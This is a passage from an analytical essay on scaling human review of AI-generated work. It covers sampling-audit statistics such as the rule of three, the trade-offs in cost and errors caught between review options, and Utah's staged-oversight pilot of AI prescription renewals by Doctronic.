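### Whether reviewers keep the skill to check

Reviewers can also get worse at checking even when they try just as hard. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed set of procedures for teams that work with AI, draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more reliable an automated industrial system is, the less practice its operator gets and the less able she is to step in when it fails. Bara expects experienced staff to catch errors well at first, then get worse over months without noticing.

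One reply is that checking usually takes less skill than doing. A programmer who couldn't write the best possible sorting program can still confirm that a list is in order. The same applies to text that can be compared with a source, and an editor will not forget how to match a number to a budget. The argument is weaker for omissions. A reporter who has covered councils for ten years notices when a story doesn't mention the auditor, but someone who has spent those years approving generated stories may never have learned that the auditor exists.

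Bara recommends that teams regularly do some delegated tasks without AI. If staff write one text in 20 themselves, and each takes £100 of their time, this costs £5,000 for every 1,000 texts. The staff-written texts give the organization an up-to-date human error rate to compare with the model's. Bara hasn't tested the procedures in a real organization, and concedes that teams under pressure may drop the safeguards first.

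### How many clean checks are enough

In a sampling audit, people check a random share of the texts. Lijo's rule of thumb for these audits comes from a short calculation. Suppose people check n texts and find no errors.

If a share p of all texts contain an error, the chance that one randomly chosen text is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the sample has to be so large that a clean result would happen only 5% of the time if the rate really were p:

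(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Therefore n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, an organization that checks 300 outputs and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors.

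The rule assumes that the auditors miss no errors. If they find only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × n), and a limit of 0.1% takes 3,750 texts. The rule also assumes that the auditors find no errors. If they find one, the limit is about 4.7/n, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 4,700 texts with only that error.

A system that meets the 0.1% error limit can easily fail a test that requires 3,000 texts in a row without an error. If its true error rate is 0.05%, its chance of passing is only about 22%. A manager who insists on a perfect record will therefore reject most systems that meet the limit, and should either take a larger sample or accept a looser limit.

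How precisely a team can estimate its error rate depends on the number of texts it checks, not their share of the total. Bara suggests that teams without past data start by checking 20% of outputs. An organization that produces 20,000 texts would then check 4,000, enough to establish an error rate below 0.1%. A team that produces 50 would check only ten, and even if all ten were clean, it couldn't rule out an error rate of 25%. Bara advises teams to adopt proper statistical methods once they have enough data.

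The fourth premise is thus realistic for large volumes of similar texts but not for rare, serious ones. A law firm that files 200 briefs a year would need 15 years of error-free briefs to establish an error rate below 0.1%, and would have changed its software many times by then. The old record may not carry over, because a model can behave differently after an update or when given a new instruction or type of document. An organization can test extraction automatically by running each new version on a few thousand documents with verified answers, but somebody has to read the new output to check summaries.

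### More texts and harder ones

Suppose a newsroom publishes 1,000 generated texts a year with a 5% error rate, and its editors catch 80% of the errors. The model makes 50 errors and the newsroom publishes 10 of them. A better model then cuts the error rate to 0.5%. Because generated text now seems safe as well as cheap, the newsroom publishes 20,000 texts a year, and its editors, with less time for each one, catch only 50% of the errors. The model now makes 100 errors a year and the newsroom publishes 50 of them, up from 10.

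The chance that a text is published with an error has fallen from 1% to 0.25%. But the newsroom now publishes five times as many errors as before, and it might face five times as many corrections or complaints.

Whether this is worse depends on what the other 19,000 texts replace. If reporters would otherwise have written them, with a 1% error rate and no check, those texts alone would have contained 190 errors, so the model has prevented many mistakes. If nobody would have written them, the additional errors are justified only if the texts are useful enough to readers. That might well be true of a weather summary for every village, but probably not of twenty versions of the same press release.

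Harder tasks can hide a model's improvement. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate on routine texts and 8% on difficult ones, and difficult texts make up a tenth of the work. The overall rate is 1.7%. A new model halves both rates, so the organization lets difficult texts grow to half of the work. The overall rate rises to 2.25%, which on its own would suggest that the new model was worse. But someone who looked only at the two separate rates would think that less checking was safe, even though errors had become more frequent overall.

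Organizations delegate more kinds of task over time. In under three years, for example, AP went from barring AI-generated publishable text to permitting AI for a long list of tasks. Delegating more to a better model is sensible, but organizations should reduce checking only for the kinds of task where its output has proved reliable.

### Four ways to check less or more

An organization with a better model can keep reviewing everything, audit a random sample, review only exceptions, or reduce review in stages. The table applies each option to the 20,000 texts above, which contain 100 errors. Checks take place before publication, cost £20 each, and find half of the errors in the texts they cover.

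| Option | Texts checked | Cost | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 20,000 | £400,000 | 50 |
| Audit a random 3,000 | 3,000 | £60,000 | About 93 |
| Review the 10% that software flags, if they contain 60% of the errors | 2,000 | £40,000 | 70 |
| Review the first 1,000, then a random 10% | 2,900 | £58,000 | About 93 |

Random audits are meant to measure the error rate. They catch few errors, so an organization that counts them as protection has misunderstood their purpose. Review by exception catches more errors per pound, but only if flagged texts contain more errors than the rest. If they didn't, the same £40,000 would catch 5 errors instead of 30. The flags will tend to miss cases in which the model is confidently wrong, so the organization also has to audit some unflagged texts.

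Full review costs £360,000 more than review by exception and prevents 20 more errors, so it is worth the money only if an error costs more than about £18,000. Most errors in local news cost less than that, but an error in a medicine list could well cost more.

Staged release is a schedule for moving between the other options. Bara proposes a detailed version with four levels, from AI that assists a person to AI that works alone within limits. To move up through the levels, a task has to complete three, then five, then eight review periods with few errors and no critical ones. It moves down immediately after one critical error or two bad periods, and any team member can trigger the move without approval. When an error could cause serious legal, financial or safety harm, the task never moves beyond full human review, however good the AI's record.

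It is sensible to make oversight harder to reduce than to increase, because pressure to save time mostly favours less oversight. But the number of review periods is a poor measure of evidence. Eight periods with ten checks each, all without errors, give 80 clean texts, which can't rule out an error rate of 3.5%.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been testing staged release with prescription renewals. In January 2026, the state let the company Doctronic use a generative AI system to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system confirms the patient's identity and prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or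 passes the case to a physician. The system can't start a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The 250-patient threshold applies to the whole system rather than to each class of drug.

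If all 250 renewals were right, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1.2%, and after 1,250 correct renewals, below about 0.24%. But 1,250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs give only six or seven cases per drug, and six correct cases can't rule out a 35% error rate for that drug. The system could handle one uncommon medicine badly and still pass both phases.

Doctronic argues for less review in the proposal attached to the agreement. Clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions, and patients who can't get a renewal may go without their medicine. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but the comparison is fair. If a busy doctor would have approved the renewal in a few seconds, a system that asks eight sets of questions could be more careful than the doctor.

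In the first results from Doctronic's Utah pilot, which cover five months, the AI recommended renewing prescriptions in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI referred the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reported. Agreement rose to 97% after a second review, according to Yesil (2026) in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the recommendations, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

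Before the launch, the company had given regulators a much higher figure. Deseret News (2026) reported that the AI's treatment plans matched physicians' 99.2% of the time across 500 urgent care cases. The two figures don't conflict, because urgent care is a different task. But anyone who had used the urgent care figure to predict the later one would have expected about one disagreement in 100, when there were actually nine.

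The AI isn't necessarily wrong when a clinician disagrees with it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. It also describes the system as generally too cautious. Excessive caution could explain unnecessary referrals, but it can't easily explain the 9%, where the AI recommended renewal and the physician initially disagreed. The state has removed one drug from the list.

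The state also had no reports of serious safety incidents, according to News From The States, although an outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The law firm Hooper Lundy said the reported incidents carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". A physician approved every renewal in the first phase, so the absence of serious harm is evidence about the AI and the physician together. It can't show what would have happened without the physician, which the state needs to know before it removes the physician.

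In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which the state had launched without consulting it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the state let the pilot continue. That response adequately addresses the first phase of the pilot but not the later ones.

The board and the state disagree about what a renewal is. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page calls it "administrative work". The board regards it as a chance to reassess the patient, and warned that people who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A physician who reviews one renewal at a time could agree with every one and still miss that harm. Yesil similarly argues that such agreement measures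 compliance with a protocol and doesn't prove that patients avoid harm from their medicines. The mitigation agreement limits how many refills a patient can get without seeing a clinician, which should reduce the problem. The state would have to follow patients' health for longer than the pilot's 12 months to find out whether it does.

The review plan has two other weaknesses. It lists agreement between the AI and physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, so officials have to decide what is good enough after they have seen the results. And in the second phase, a physician may discover a mistake when the patient already has the pills. She can phone the patient, but by then the review mainly measures errors.

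Utah is meanwhile widening the range of tasks. In October 2026 it announced new pilots with outside evaluators, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). A first prescription for acne is harder than a renewal because no clinician has already decided that the drug suits the patient, so Doctronic's results can't justify less review of first prescriptions.

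A draft law that Utah published on 24 November would classify AI systems partly by their level of review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review, which the draft defines as a provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. By that definition, neither a later review nor a monthly sample would count. Doctronic's system would probably change class as it moved through its phases, even if the software stayed the same. The state is still inviting comments on the draft.

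### Tasks that no reviewer can check

The case for reducing oversight as models improve assumes that somebody can recognize an error. When nobody can, an organization can't measure the error rate, so it has no basis for claiming that the rate has fallen. For example, a consultancy might ask a model whether a client should enter the Brazilian market. If the partners couldn't have answered the question themselves, their approval of the model's answer provides no protection against errors.

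Bara advises against delegating such a task unless someone can verify the result, and recommends building automatic tests rather than relying on what he calls "performative human review". This has worked in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention that software has formally verified AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. A mathematician can trust such a result without following every step because a program has checked them all, but no program can check advice about Brazil in this way.

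An organization can check some outputs, such as sales forecasts, by recording them and comparing them with what happened a year later, as it could with a human forecaster's. With 12 forecasts a year, it will learn slowly, and suppliers will have replaced the model several times before the organization has a useful record. Until then, it can ask the model for reasons and evidence that people can check, which will expose some bad answers. An answer can still be wrong when every cited fact is true, so the organization should limit how much it stakes on any one answer, for example by opening one small office in São Paulo before committing to ten.
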